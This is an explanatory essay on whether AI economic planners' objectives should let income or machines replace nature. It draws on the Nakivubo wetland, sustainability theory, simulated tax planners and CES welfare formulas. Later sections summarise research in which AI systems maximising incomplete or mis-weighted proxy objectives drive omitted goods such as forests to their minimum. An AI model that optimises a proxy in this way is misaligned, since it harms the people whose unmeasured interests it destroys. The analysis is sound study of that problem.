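# Whether AI economic planners should treat nature as substitutable

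## Natural capital, sustainability and the objectives of planners

An economic plan needs an aim, such as higher output, lower costs or more equal incomes. When software draws up the plan, its designers have to express that aim as a quantity the software can increase or reduce. Economists have argued since the 1970s over whether such a quantity should treat nature as replaceable, so that new machines or higher incomes can compensate for the loss of a forest or a fishery.

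The Nakivubo papyrus swamp in Kampala, Uganda, lies between the city and the bay of Lake Victoria that supplied all of Kampala's piped water. In the late 1990s it received wastewater equal to the raw sewage of some 465,000 people, about 40 per cent of the population. According to Emerton, Iyango and colleagues (1999), in *The Present Economic Value of Nakivubo Urban Wetland, Uganda*, the swamp removed about 43 per cent of the nitrogen, 22 per cent of the phosphorus and many of the bacteria before the water reached the bay. Nobody paid for this treatment. Developers wanted the land, which was cheap and close to the centre. Planners knew what building on it would bring in jobs and income, but made no allowance for what the city would lose.

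Emerton and colleagues estimated that loss by calculating what Kampala would have to spend without the swamp. Extending the sewage works would cost about 1.5 billion Ugandan shillings a year, plus just under 100 million for raised latrines in the settlements along the swamp's edge. Alternatively, the city could move its drinking-water intake and build a new treatment plant for about 2.7 billion a year. They added the value of the crops, papyrus, bricks and fish that people took from the swamp and subtracted the cost of channels to spread the wastewater across it, for a total of roughly 1.8 to 2.5 billion shillings a year. They left out wildlife, cultural value and groundwater recharge.

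The conversion continued. InfoNile's *Swamp City* cites a 2015 Makerere University study which found that 56 per cent of the original wetland had been modified, mainly by industry and small farms. Contamination forced the water utility, the National Water & Sewerage Corporation, to move its intake pipe deeper into the lake. The utility has since built a wastewater plant at Nakivubo that can treat 45,000 cubic metres a day, and a new drinking-water works at Katosi with 54 kilometres of water main.

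Suppose an AI system had made these choices after being told only to raise the city's output, meaning the market value of the goods and services it produces. The factories on the drained land add to output, and so does the treatment plant, since building and running it both count as production. The swamp's cleaning had no price, so losing it subtracts nothing from output. Dirty water might lower output later by making workers ill or spoiling a brewery's supply, but unless the system's model of the economy included these effects, it would count the result simply as a gain.

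Draining the swamp was not necessarily a mistake. A modern plant may clean water better than a half-drained swamp, and factories employ people in a poor city. But the system in the example would have made the same choice however much the swamp was worth.

### AI economic planners and their objectives

An AI economic planner is an AI system that chooses or recommends taxes, prices, investment or resource use for an economy or a large part of one. Researchers have built several for simulated economies. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes one of them, the AI Economist, which has two layers. In the lower layer, simulated workers decide how much to work, each trying to do as well as possible after tax. In the upper layer, a planner sets the tax brackets, and a training process adjusts its choices by trial and error as the workers respond. *LLM Economist* (2025)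 uses a language model as the planner. The model proposes a new tax schedule every "year" of 128 simulated steps, and workers adapt to each schedule while it is in force.

A planner's objective is the quantity it is built to maximize or minimize. The AI Economist offers two objectives. One adds up everybody's well-being, with more weight on the poor. The other multiplies productivity by a measure of equality, so doubling productivity exactly makes up for halving equality. For example, an economy with equality of 0.8 and productivity of 100 scores 80, and so does one with equality of 0.4 and productivity of 200. The planner would act on this trade-off even if nobody had judged it fair.

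Output and productivity are also proxies, which are measurable objectives that designers use in place of what people care about, usually because the real thing is hard to measure. Governments track output because higher output often goes with better lives. In Kampala the two might not go together, because clean water from a swamp improves lives without passing through a market.

### Natural capital and what flows from it

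Natural capital means the stocks of nature (forests, soils, fisheries, minerals, a stable climate) that yield benefits over time. Some people dislike the term because it seems to turn nature into merchandise. In *Use and Abuse of the 'Natural Capital' Concept*, the ecological economist Herman Daly (2014) concedes this danger but points to an older meaning of "capital", which referred to heads of cattle. The herd is the stock, and its yearly increase is the flow, which the owner can live on without shrinking the herd.

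Confusing a natural stock with the flow it yields makes depletion look like high output. A country that fells an entire forest in one year reports a record timber harvest, and a planner whose objective includes only annual output cannot distinguish this harvest from one the forest could supply indefinitely.

Living stocks also behave differently from mineral ones. Costanza and Daly (1992), in *Natural Capital and Sustainable Development*, compare living natural capital to a machine that maintains itself on sunlight, and deposits of oil or ore to an inventory, which yields little until it is extracted and is then gone. A forest gives timber when people cut it and holds soil in place when they leave it standing, but too much cutting reduces both. Ecosystem services are benefits from living natural capital, such as pollination, flood control or, at Nakivubo, water purification.

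Some of what nature provides is an input to production. Timber goes into houses, and a river that carries off waste saves a factory the cost of treating it. People value other things directly, such as a view or a walk in the woods. Figuières, Guyomard and Rotillon (2010), in *Sustainable Development*, add that people can value a forest simply because it exists. Dietz and Neumayer (2006), in *Weak and Strong Sustainability in the SEEA*, sort the functions of natural capital into four groups: raw materials, the absorption of waste, amenity, and the basic life support that the other three depend on. Raw materials and waste absorption are mostly inputs, amenity is mostly valued for itself, and life support is both.

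A planner's objective can include an input indirectly, through whatever the input helps to produce. But a landscape that people love for its own sake counts only if whoever writes the objective includes it explicitly.

### Elasticity of substitution

Substitutability is usually a matter of degree. Economists measure it with the elasticity of substitution, which is higher when one thing can more easily replace another. For example, a cook can fry an onion in butter or olive oil. Suppose butter becomes 10 per cent more expensive relative to oil, and the cook, still making the same meals, lowers the ratio of butter to oil by 20 per cent. The elasticity between the two is then about 2. If the ratio falls by only 5 per cent, the elasticity is about 0.5.

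When the elasticity of substitution between two things is zero, neither can replace the other. This is nearly true of left and right gloves, since people want one left glove for each right glove however cheap left gloves become. When the elasticity is infinite, the two things are interchangeable, like the same oil sold under different labels. Multiplying two quantities, as the AI Economist's score does with productivity and equality, fixes the elasticity between them at one.

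A single number for how well one thing replaces another can be misleading. In Daly, Jacobs and Skolimowski's *Discussion of Wilfred Beckerman's article 'Sustainable Development'* (1995), Daly observes that a right glove turned inside out will pass for a left one. A little replacement may therefore be possible even between things that people basically need together, so a measurement taken over a small change may be a poor guide to a large one. The number also depends on the use. Bricks replace timber quite well in a wall, but they are a poor replacement for trees that people want to walk among.

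### Weak and strong sustainability

Weak sustainability requires only that total capital not fall, so other capital of equal value can replace lost natural capital. Strong sustainability requires maintaining natural capital, or a critical part of it, regardless of gains in other capital.

The weak position grew out of economists' replies to *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report on whether a finite planet could sustain industrial civilisation. In 1974 Robert Solow studied growth in an economy where machines could replace an exhaustible resource. In 1977 John Hartwick proposed, in *Intergenerational Equity and the Investing of Rents from Exhaustible Resources* (reprinted in 2017), that a generation using up such a resource should invest the proceeds in machines. The strong position developed around 1990, in David Pearce's work on keeping capital constant and in *Toward Some Operational Principles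 of Sustainable Development* (1990), where Daly held that natural capital itself must stay intact.

Detractors of Solow and Hartwick's position gave it the name "weak", according to Godin, David and colleagues (2022) in *A strong sustainability approach to development trajectories*. The name can mislead, because the position does impose a rule. In *Almost Practical Step Toward Sustainability*, published by *Resources*, Solow formulated it as an injunction "to preserve productive capacity for the indefinite future". A country that sells its oil and spends all the money on consumption breaks this rule.

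The term "strong sustainability" can mislead too. Daly rejected what he called absurdly strong sustainability, under which no species could go extinct and nobody could mine anything. Dietz and Neumayer find two less extreme versions in the literature. One maintains the total value of natural capital, so one part of nature can replace another. The other maintains physical amounts, such as hectares or tonnes of fish, of critical natural capital, which performs essential functions and which nothing else can replace.

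Suppose a country has forests worth 100 and factories worth 200. It fells forest worth 30 and builds new factories worth 35. Total capital rises from 300 to 305, which satisfies the weak rule. The country breaks the version of the strong rule that protects the total value of natural capital, unless it also restores other natural capital worth 30. Under the version that protects only critical natural capital, compliance depends on which forest it felled. If the only critical forest is the one above the city's reservoir, the country complies as long as that forest still stands.

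Adding the value of forests to that of factories requires a common unit, and market prices are often unsuitable. Economists instead use an accounting price, or shadow price, which is the contribution to well-being of one more unit of an asset, whether or not the asset has a market price. Land in Nakivubo was cheap to buy, but its accounting price would have to include the value of the sewage treatment it provided.

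### Nature ignored, counted or protected

A planner's objective can ignore nature entirely, even when the planner's model of the economy includes natural resources. *Social World Model-Augmented Mechanism Design Policy Learning* (2025) describes the AI Economist's simulated world, where workers gather wood and stone to build houses and the planner's score combines productivity and equality. Unharvested wood adds nothing to that score. A planner with this kind of objective would drain the Nakivubo wetland for any gain in output, however small.

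Designers can instead count nature as one part of a total, alongside income, machines and anything else they include. A planner with the 1999 estimate in its objective would leave the swamp alone unless the new development brought in more than about 2 billion shillings a year. Emerton and colleagues did their study so that the wetland's benefits would be weighed against the gains from conversion, and they did not ask for a ban. Counting nature this way may protect a great deal of it if the accounting price is high, but in most formulas of this type a large enough gain elsewhere can outweigh any loss of nature.

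Protecting nature separately removes that possibility. This usually means setting a floor, a minimum level of a natural stock that a plan may not go below, whatever the gain. About 2.9 square kilometres of the swamp remained unconverted in 1999. With a floor at that level, the planner could still look for the best plan in every other respect, but it would have to reject any plan that left less swamp, even one that promised 20 billion shillings a year.

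Weak sustainability corresponds to counting nature in a planner's objective, and strong sustainability to protecting it. An objective that ignores nature satisfies neither, since the planner cannot tell whether new capital has made up for a loss it never measured. The boundary between counting and protecting is not sharp, because a natural stock's value in the objective can rise so steeply as the stock grows scarce that no realistic gain would make up for losing the last of it. The planner will then behave much as it would with a floor on that stock.

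### A question of fact and of ethics

Should an AI economic planner's objective allow other capital, or income, to compensate for a loss of nature? If so, for which parts of nature, and on what terms?

Part of this is factual. Engineers can find out whether a treatment plant removes as much nitrogen as a swamp did, what it costs to run, and whether floods get worse without the swamp. Other facts are harder to establish because they concern technology and ecosystems many decades ahead. For this reason, Dietz and Neumayer conclude that science cannot refute either the weak or the strong position outright, though one may be more plausible than the other in particular circumstances.

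The remaining disagreement is ethical, and people could agree on every measurement without resolving it. Suppose the plant does everything the swamp did for Kampala's water, and the factories make its residents' grandchildren richer. Some people would say that nobody has wronged those grandchildren, because we owe our descendants only the means to live at least as well as we do. Others would say that the swamp was partly theirs and that money is not the same thing.

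Neither part can be settled entirely without the other. Figuières and colleagues give the example of sharing oil equally among all generations, which seems fair only if one ignores that the oil is running out and most future generations will have none. They also point out that ecologists may be able to say how much forest an ecosystem needs to survive, but many different policies would preserve that much, and ecology does not determine which to choose.

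## What AI planners are told to maximise and what happens to the rest

Research groups usually publish the objectives of the planners they build, so readers can check what each objective counts and whether nature could run short in the economy the planner manages.

### Wood and stone in the AI Economist

In *The AI Economist*, Zheng, Trott and colleagues (2021) trained their tax planner in a small simulated world called Gather-Trade-Build. The version with four workers is a 25-by-25 grid. Workers gather wood and stone, which they can sell for coins or use to build houses. Each house takes one unit of wood and one of stone, and pays its builder between 10 and 30 coins, depending on the builder's skill. A run lasts ten tax years of 100 steps each. At the start of every year, the planner sets a tax rate for each of seven income brackets, and the revenue goes back to the workers in equal shares.

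A worker's well-being rises with the coins it holds, though by less for each extra coin, and falls with the labour it has done. The planner's reward at each step is the change in social welfare since the previous step. One definition of social welfare is the workers' well-being, weighted so that a worker with 50 coins counts twice as much as one with 100. Another is equality times productivity, where productivity is the total number of coins the workers hold and equality runs from 0, when one worker has all the coins, to 1, when all have the same number.

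Standing trees add nothing under either definition, and neither does wood in a worker's stores until somebody sells it or builds with it.

In this world the omission can do no lasting damage. Wood and stone appear on particular squares. After a worker empties one, the resource has a 1 per cent chance of reappearing at each step, which takes about 100 steps, or one tax year. That chance stays the same however heavily the workers harvest, and the rules forbid building on these squares. Repeated clearing can strip a real forest of its soil and seed trees, so that it stops growing back.

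The planner received market prices, tax rates and each worker's holdings, but no map of the resources. In pilot experiments, Zheng and colleagues found that leaving out the map made no difference to performance, which is unsurprising because no resource in the simulation can be permanently used up.

With four workers, the trained planner scored more than 12 per cent higher on its own measure, equality times productivity, than a well-known formula for optimal taxes by the economist Emmanuel Saez. Zheng and colleagues warned that the results were not ready for use in real policy, and they were not studying the environment. Every resource in Gather-Trade-Build comes back, so the planner's success there does not show how it would treat a resource that doesn't.

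### Land and consumption in GATE

In *GATE*, the research group Epoch AI (2025) modelled how the world economy might change as AI systems take over human work. GATE is a forecasting model, not an AI planner, but it calculates what an imaginary planner with full control over investment would do, so Epoch AI did not have to guess how the markets for AI would work.

This imaginary planner divides output between consumption and several kinds of investment: computer hardware, research on hardware and software, and ordinary machines and buildings. Its objective is the total, over all future time t, of

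e^(−(β − g)t) × (c^(1 − η) − 1) / (1 − η)

Here c is consumption per person, β is the rate at which the planner discounts the future, g is the growth rate of the population, and η sets how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. When η is 1, the formula becomes a logarithm, and doubling a poor person's consumption adds as much value as doubling a rich person's.

Nature can enter GATE through production. Output is

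Y = A × T^(1 − α − μ) × K^α × F^μ

where A is the level of technology, T is work done by people and AI systems, K is machines and buildings, and F is a factor in fixed supply, which Epoch AI describes as land or natural resources. Users of the model can choose μ, which sets how much F matters. A higher μ makes fixed land a heavier drag on growth.

Epoch AI's model has rules for how labour, machines, hardware, software and computing power change over time, but it keeps F, which includes land, constant. A shortage of land can limit growth in this model, but growth cannot degrade the land, even if output rises a hundredfold. Because the objective counts only consumption, a forest that people love but do not use for production would add nothing to it.

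Epoch AI acknowledges that the model gives users little choice over how far machines and fixed resources can replace each other. The model does limit computing based on the heat that computers give off, and a version with faster technological progress would probably need further limits on energy and raw materials. These constraints all concern how nature can hold back production, not the damage production can do to nature.

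Gather-Trade-Build regrows its forest automatically, and GATE holds its land constant. Neither contains a natural stock that a bad policy could destroy.

### Planners of 2025 and 2026

Several newer planners also set taxes. *TaxAgent* (2025) evaluates a language model's tax schedules on equality and productivity. The model outperformed three other tax systems, including the Saez formula, by raising equality without losing much productivity. *LLM Economist* compares tax schedules by the social welfare of 100 simulated workers, who choose to work between 0 and 100 hours a week. In *ADAGE* (2025), a simulated government sets taxes to maximise the social welfare of households over their lifetimes.

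Welfare rose under the *ADAGE* government because households worked less. A planner built to maximise output would have counted this as a failure, since free time adds nothing to output. Designers can still give free time value by including it in their formula for well-being, as Zheng and colleagues did by subtracting labour. Designers evidently can include things that markets leave out when they think them important enough, but Zheng and colleagues included only leisure and not standing trees.

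In *Alignment of a Total Automation Economy*, the computer scientist McAllester (2026) proposes an objective for an economy in which AI does all the work, including management. The economy would maximise consumption weighted by market price, which is the amount of each good that reaches consumers multiplied by its price, added up across all goods. McAllester compares buying a product to voting for its production, and concedes that this gives rich people more votes than poor people.

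In McAllester's model, natural resources are an endowment, a supply that arrives at a constant rate whatever the economy does. A fishery would supply, say, 100 tonnes of fish a year. A plan could use all 100 tonnes every year without reducing the next year's supply, although real fish stocks can collapse when fished that heavily.

Goods that industry uses up entirely have a price of zero in this objective because no consumer buys them. The optimisation still gives them a shadow price based on what they contribute to goods that people buy. Timber used only for furniture would get a shadow price this way, but a swamp's flood control would get one only if the designers had listed it as something that production needs. McAllester presents the model as static and leaves open whether automated pursuit of this objective would go wrong as the economy evolves.

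*Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) compares a computer planner with simulated markets in invented economies of 150 sectors. Its scoring function is a weighted sum of eleven kinds of loss, including unmet essential needs, inequality, corruption and environmental burden. The program draws the weights at random, raises those on essential needs and on rights to 0.12 if they are lower, and then rescales all eleven to add up to 1. As a result, the environment gets less than one-eleventh of the total weight on average.

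In a weighted sum like this, improvements elsewhere can always make up for more pollution. If environmental burden has a weight of 0.09 and unmet essential needs a weight of 0.12, a rise of 0.1 in environmental burden counts as much as a rise of 0.075 in unmet essential needs.

The planner in this test estimates demand, works out how much each sector must produce to supply consumers and the other sectors, and gives priority to essential goods, aiming to meet at least 94 per cent of the demand for them where capacity allows. It does not try to minimise the score, and none of its rules responds to pollution. The scoring function adds environmental burden only afterwards, and it measures the pollution that comes with delivered goods, not the condition of any forest or fishery. The planner still beat the simulated markets on this score under every set of weights, although Fernández Salguero stresses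 that several design choices favoured it.

Other researchers start from ecology. *Critical Mathematical Economics and Progressive Computer Science* (2025) proposes using reinforcement learning (training by trial and error on a reward) to study the flow of materials through the European economy. The data would come from digital passports for products sold in the EU. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) criticises macroeconomic models of AI for focusing mainly on automating labour, and points to ecological models such as EUROGREEN as a more complete alternative. A planner with such a model could predict that a policy would ruin a fishery, but it would act on the prediction only if the ruin lowered its score on its objective or broke a limit set by its designers.

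All of these systems are simulations or proposals, and none decides policy for a real country. We therefore have to rely mostly on theory to predict what would happen to the things their objectives leave out.

### Why omitted goods fall to their minimum

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a general model that describes the world by a list of attributes people care about, such as food, leisure or forest. People always prefer more of each attribute. Resources are limited, so the attributes cannot all be at their maximum at once, and each has a minimum level. A designer gives an AI system an objective that includes only some of the attributes. The system then changes the world step by step until the objective is as high as it can go.

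Suppose a region has 60 units of farmland and 40 of forest, and a planner is told to maximise farmland alone. Converting one unit of forest to farmland raises the objective from 60 to 61, and each further unit adds one more. The planner therefore converts all the forest, leaving 100 units of farmland.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a general version of this as their Theorem 1. If the system settles on a final state, every attribute missing from its objective will be at its lowest possible level. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the system could lower it a little and use the freed resources to raise something the objective does count. That would increase the objective, so the state could not have been final. This holds however small the gain, so a planner that counts only food would clear a forest for one extra sack of grain.

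The proof assumes that every attribute competes with the others for resources, but many parts of nature help production. Suppose a planner has 100 units of land to divide between farm and forest. Each unit of farmland yields one unit of food if at least 20 units of forest remain to shelter bees and hold back floods, and half a unit otherwise. A planner that maximises food will keep 20 units of forest and farm the other 80, which yields 80 units of food. Clearing all the forest would yield only 50.

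A planner may preserve some of what its objective omits. If its model of the economy includes how forests shelter the bees that pollinate crops and reduce flooding on farmland, it will keep as much forest as the farms need and clear the rest, including any forest that people value only for walking in.

### How much harm the loss does

Theorem 1 shows how much forest will be left, but not whether anyone will be worse off. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that the outcome "may not even be suboptimal". Whether it is suboptimal depends on how farm and forest together contribute to welfare. The table applies three possible measures of welfare to the land example.

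| Measure of welfare | Elasticity of substitution | Before: F = 60, N = 40 | After: F = 100, N = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of F and N | Infinite | 50 | 50 |
| Square of the mean of their square roots | 2 | 49.5 | 25 |
| Square root of F times N | 1 | 49 | 0 |

If welfare is the average of farmland and forest, a unit of farmland replaces a unit of forest perfectly, and converting the whole forest to farmland leaves welfare unchanged. If welfare is the square of the mean of their square roots, farmland only partly replaces forest, and the same conversion cuts welfare by about half. If welfare is the square root of their product, the conversion reduces welfare to zero, because any amount of farmland multiplied by zero is zero.

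The planner, its objective and its final plan are the same in every row, so the harm done by leaving forest out of the objective depends on how easily farmland can replace forest.

The harm may also come late. Under the measure that multiplies F and N, clearing the first 20 units of forest lowers welfare from 49 to 40, and clearing the remaining 20 lowers it to 0. In a region that starts with 20 units of farm and 80 of forest, clearing raises welfare from 40 to 50 until the land is evenly divided, then lowers it.

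Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same pattern in an example about a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but the system's objective includes only two of these. Total value rose at first and later fell, whichever two the objective included. Likewise, a planner that maximises output could make people better off for years, but that would not be evidence that it should continue.

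### When an incomplete objective must end badly

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also looked for conditions under which an incomplete objective is certain to do harm. Their Theorem 2 requires that pushing the world far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. Formally, the set of feasible states with welfare at or above any given level must be compact. The theorem also requires that at least one omitted attribute can fall far enough. Under these conditions, the system will eventually push welfare below any given level.

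Among the feasible states that provide at least a given level of welfare, one scores highest on the system's objective. If the omitted attribute can fall further than it does in that state, the system can trade away more of it for a higher score. The system must then end up in a state below that level of welfare.

Compactness fails in the land example if welfare is the average of farm and forest. Each unit of cleared forest yields one unit of farm, which is worth just as much, so welfare stays the same however much forest is cleared. Perfect substitution alone does not cause this failure. If each extra unit of farm used up more forest than the one before, continued clearing would eventually reduce welfare even under the average. Compactness is more likely to hold when each extra unit of a good is worth less than the one before or requires giving up more of other goods.

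The philosopher Neth (2026), in *Against Proxy Optimization*, objects that the theorem establishes harm only if the omitted attribute can fall far enough, which may not be possible in reality. In Neth's example, people care about the sum of happiness and beauty, neither of which can go below zero, and the objective contains only happiness. The system always ends with about 4.25 units of happiness and no beauty. This leaves people slightly better off if the world started with 2 units of each, a total of 4, but worse off if it started with 3 units of each, a total of 6.

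The same thing can happen with land. Suppose 30 units of the forest are too steep to farm. The planner would have to stop at 70 units of farm and 30 of forest, and the square root of F times N would fall only from 49 to about 46.

Neth also points out that the theorem excludes every case with a limit to how bad things can get. In the land example, welfare cannot fall below zero under any of the three measures. Yet a planner that cuts it from 49 to zero has clearly done harm, so the condition in Theorem 2 misses cases it ought to cover.

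Neth suggests a different condition, Actual Balance. It holds if some omitted good is above its minimum now and every achievable world with that good at its minimum is worse than the present one. When it holds, a system that keeps maximising its incomplete objective will eventually leave people worse off than if it had done nothing. The land example meets this condition under both measures that involve square roots, since no achievable amount of farmland makes up for having no forest, but not under the average, where 100 units of farmland are exactly as good as the present mixture.

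Applied to nature, Actual Balance implies that nothing the economy could produce would make up for reducing a particular forest or fishery to its minimum. Someone who thinks that treatment plants and higher incomes can replace the Nakivubo swamp would reject this claim for the swamp, but could still accept it for a stable climate. The mathematics cannot settle the disagreement, because whether something can be replaced is one of its inputs.

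These results also concern the eventual outcome of optimisation, not its speed. Neth notes that optimising an incomplete objective may improve matters in the short run. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that people can avoid the loss, at least in theory, by requiring the system to leave the omitted attributes unchanged or by continuing to correct its objective as it works.

### Objectives that count everything at the wrong rates

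Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) found in *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* that adding the forest to the objective may not be enough to protect it. They studied objectives that increase with everything people care about but trade those things off at the wrong rates.

One example is an AI system that runs a restaurant on a budget. Its objective increases with the number of meals it serves and with customer satisfaction. Better ingredients make customers happier but leave money for fewer meals. Depending on how the objective weighs the two, the system may serve as many meals as it can afford and sacrifice satisfaction completely.

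Cross and colleagues prove a general result about the Pareto frontier, the set of plans where nobody can get more of one thing without giving up some of another. They show that if resources are limited, a powerful enough system can end up at any plan on the frontier, including the one people like least, even when its objective increases with everything they value. Such an objective still gives some protection, because the system will not end up with a plan that wastes resources.

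Checking an objective against ordinary cases may not reveal the problem. In another example from Cross and colleagues, an AI system controls two railway switches, which together allow four settings. An objective could agree with people's values about three of the settings and give its highest score to the fourth, in which two trains crash. Similarly, designers of an economic planner might test its objective on moderate plans and find nothing wrong, and the planner might then choose an extreme plan that nobody tested.

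Cross and colleagues emphasise that they have proved only that such objectives exist, not that they are likely. Estimating that likelihood would require knowing how often training produces each kind of objective. They also concede that one of the disastrous objectives they construct is not particularly natural.

However, some intuitive objectives do go wrong, because they can easily reward output as an end rather than as a means to better lives. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a case in which an agent can stay at an intermediate goal or try to move on to the final one. If the objective gives even a small reward for being at the intermediate goal, staying there for good can earn the highest average reward. Similarly, a planner with a small reward for building factories might keep building them long after doing so had stopped improving anyone's life.

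Suppose the designers in the land example choose the objective 0.51F + 0.49N, which gives forest (N) nearly as much weight as farmland (F). Clearing a unit of forest still raises the objective by 0.02, so the planner clears all of it, just as it did when the objective ignored forest. If people's welfare is really the average of F and N, clearing the forest does no harm. If it is the square root of F times N, welfare again falls from 49 to 0.

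If the designers multiply instead of adding, using F^0.8 × N^0.2, the planner stops at 80 units of farm and 20 of forest, and the square root of F times N falls only to 40. The weights are far less accurate than before, since farmland now gets four times the weight of forest rather than an equal weight. But this objective does much less damage because, when the terms are multiplied, no amount of farmland can make up for losing the last of the forest.

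## How a formula decides whether nature can be replaced

Adding farmland to forest and multiplying the two are both cases of one formula, with different elasticities of substitution. All three measures of welfare in the land example fit this formula, and so does the equation for output in GATE.

### The constant-elasticity formula

Drupp, Turk and colleagues (2024), in *Global evidence on the income elasticity of willingness to pay*, write the formula for two goods. C is the consumption of goods that people make and sell, and E is what people enjoy directly from nature, such as clean air or a landscape. Welfare is

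U = [w × C^((σ − 1)/σ) + (1 − w) × E^((σ − 1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ − 1))

The weight w lies between 0 and 1 and sets how much consumption counts relative to nature. σ (sigma) is the elasticity of substitution between the two. Economists call this the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) formula because σ stays the same however much C and E change.

The formula for U raises C and E to the power (σ − 1)/σ, takes their weighted average, and raises the result to the inverse power, σ/(σ − 1). When σ is 0.5, the first power is −1, so the formula averages 1/C and 1/E and takes the reciprocal. If E is tiny, 1/E is enormous and dominates the average, however large C is. When σ is 2, the first power is one half, so the formula averages square roots, and a tiny E adds very little to the average.

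As σ grows without limit, the power approaches 1 and U becomes the weighted sum wC + (1 − w)E. As σ approaches 1, U approaches C^w × E^(1 − w), which economists call the Cobb-Douglas function. As σ approaches 0, U approaches the smaller of C and E. Economists call this case fixed proportions, and in it, once C reaches E, extra consumption adds nothing to U without extra nature.

### Ten times the consumption and a twentieth of the nature

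Suppose consumption has a weight of 0.9 and nature a weight of 0.1. If we measure each relative to its present level, both start at 1, and so does welfare, whatever σ is. Now suppose a plan raises consumption tenfold and cuts nature by 95 per cent, to 0.05.

| Elasticity σ | Formula for welfare | Welfare when C = 10, E = 0.05 | C needed to keep welfare at 1 when E = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite | 0.9C + 0.1E | 9.0 | 1.11 |
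| 2 | (0.9√C + 0.1√E)² | 8.2 | 1.18 |
| 1 | C^0.9 × E^0.1 | 5.9 | 1.39 |
| 0.5 | 1/(0.9/C + 0.1/E) | 0.48 | No amount is enough |
| 0 | The smaller of C and E | 0.05 | No amount is enough |

A planner with the simple sum as its objective would score this plan as a ninefold gain. With the same weights but an elasticity of 0.5, it would score the plan as a loss of more than half.

Under Cobb-Douglas, welfare is zero once nature is gone, but this gives nature little protection in practice. If nature fell to a millionth of its present level, consumption would have to rise to only about 4.6 times its present level to compensate.

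Designers would struggle to discover the right σ by asking people about small changes, because the formulas differ substantially only under conditions that nobody has experienced. If consumption rises by 10 per cent and nature falls by 10 per cent, welfare is 1.080 under the simple sum, 1.078 under Cobb-Douglas and 1.076 with an elasticity of 0.5. At the starting point, all three formulas give one unit of nature the same accounting price, 0.11 units of consumption. After the drastic plan, that price is still 0.11 under the simple sum, but about 22 under Cobb-Douglas and about 4,400 with an elasticity of 0.5.

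An objective that leaves out σ still assumes a value for it. Drupp and colleagues point out that when governments appraise policies without allowing for limited substitution, they implicitly treat ecosystem services and market goods as perfect substitutes. A team that tells its planner to maximise income plus the value of nature at today's prices has made the same assumption (the top row of the table), perhaps without noticing.

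### A critical level inside a smooth formula

With an elasticity of 0.5, welfare is 1/(0.9/C + 0.1/E). As consumption grows, 0.9/C shrinks towards zero, so welfare rises towards ten times E but never reaches it. When E is 0.05, welfare stays below 0.5 however much consumption grows.

The consumption needed to hold welfare at 1 rises steeply as nature declines. It is 1.8 when nature is at 0.2, 9.9 at 0.11, and about 91 at 0.101. When nature is at 0.1 or below, no amount of consumption is enough, so the formula implies a critical level of nature even though it has no kink or explicit limit there.

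For any elasticity below 1, the critical level in this example is 0.1^(σ/(1 − σ)). That is 0.46 when σ is 0.25, 0.1 when σ is 0.5, and 0.01 when σ is two-thirds. When σ is 0.9, the critical level is one-billionth of present nature, which is practically no protection. An objective with an elasticity just below 1 would therefore permit almost everything that Cobb-Douglas permits, even though economists often treat an elasticity of 1 as the dividing line between nature that other goods can replace and nature they cannot.

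This kind of critical level comes from what people want, not from ecology, so it would be the same for a swamp that recovers from any damage and for one that collapses after losing half its area. It also depends on how well off people expect to be. For example, nature would have to stay above 0.2 to keep welfare at 2 instead of 1.

A planner that adds up welfare over many years could still let nature fall below the critical level if a few decades of very high consumption outweighed the later losses.

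### A subsistence need for nature

Designers can also write into the formula a minimum need for a good such as food, water or air. Baumgärtner, Drupp and Quaas (2013) do this in *Subsistence and substitutability in consumer preferences*, developing a suggestion by the economist Geoffrey Heal. Below the minimum, people will not give up any of the good for any amount of other things. Above it, they trade as in the ordinary CES formula, except that only the amount beyond the minimum counts.

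Suppose people need 0.1 units of nature. Above that level, Cobb-Douglas welfare is C^0.9 × (E − 0.1)^0.1. The drastic plan leaves nature at 0.05, which is below the minimum, so a tenfold rise in consumption cannot make up for the shortfall. If the plan left nature at 0.15, welfare would be 5.9. A planner could therefore still gain by using up most of the nature above the minimum.

The elasticity in this version is no longer constant. It falls as nature declines, from 0.91 at the present level of nature to 0.55 at 0.2, 0.18 at 0.11, and zero at the need. A researcher who measured the elasticity today would get a value close to 1, as in an ordinary Cobb-Douglas function, and could easily miss the need.

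Baumgärtner and colleagues also show that the elasticity rises with income, because richer people buy more of the needed good and move further from the minimum. This is reassuring for food but less so for a stable climate, which nobody can buy more of for personal use.

### Whether consumption can outlast an exhaustible resource

The same formula can describe production, with machines and raw materials in place of consumption and nature. In 1974 *The Review of Economic Studies* published three papers on economies that depend on an exhaustible resource such as oil, one by Solow, one by Joseph Stiglitz, and one by Partha Dasgupta and Heal. *Natural resources in the theory of production* (Couix, 2019) reconstructs Solow's and Stiglitz's arguments and the long controversy that followed.

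Solow asked whether a population of constant size could keep the same consumption per head for ever. In his model, output Q comes from machines (K), labour (L) and a flow of the resource (R) drawn from a finite stock. Whatever people do not consume becomes new machines. The machines never wear out, extraction costs nothing and technology does not improve.

If the elasticity of substitution between the inputs is above 1, people can produce something without any of the resource, so consumption can last. Solow set this case aside because the resource then poses no real problem.

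If the elasticity is below 1, the output that each unit of the resource can support is limited, for the same reason that welfare could not exceed ten times E. With an elasticity of 0.5 and a weight of 0.1 on the resource, output stays below ten units per unit of resource, however many machines there are. A stock of 1,000 units could then support less than 10,000 units of output in total, so no constant level of consumption above zero could last forever.

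The case between them is the Cobb-Douglas function

Q = K^α × R^β × L^γ

where α, β and γ add up to 1. Production stops without the resource, but output per unit of resource has no upper limit. Solow proved that constant consumption is possible if, and only if, α is greater than β, meaning that machines matter more to production than the resource does.

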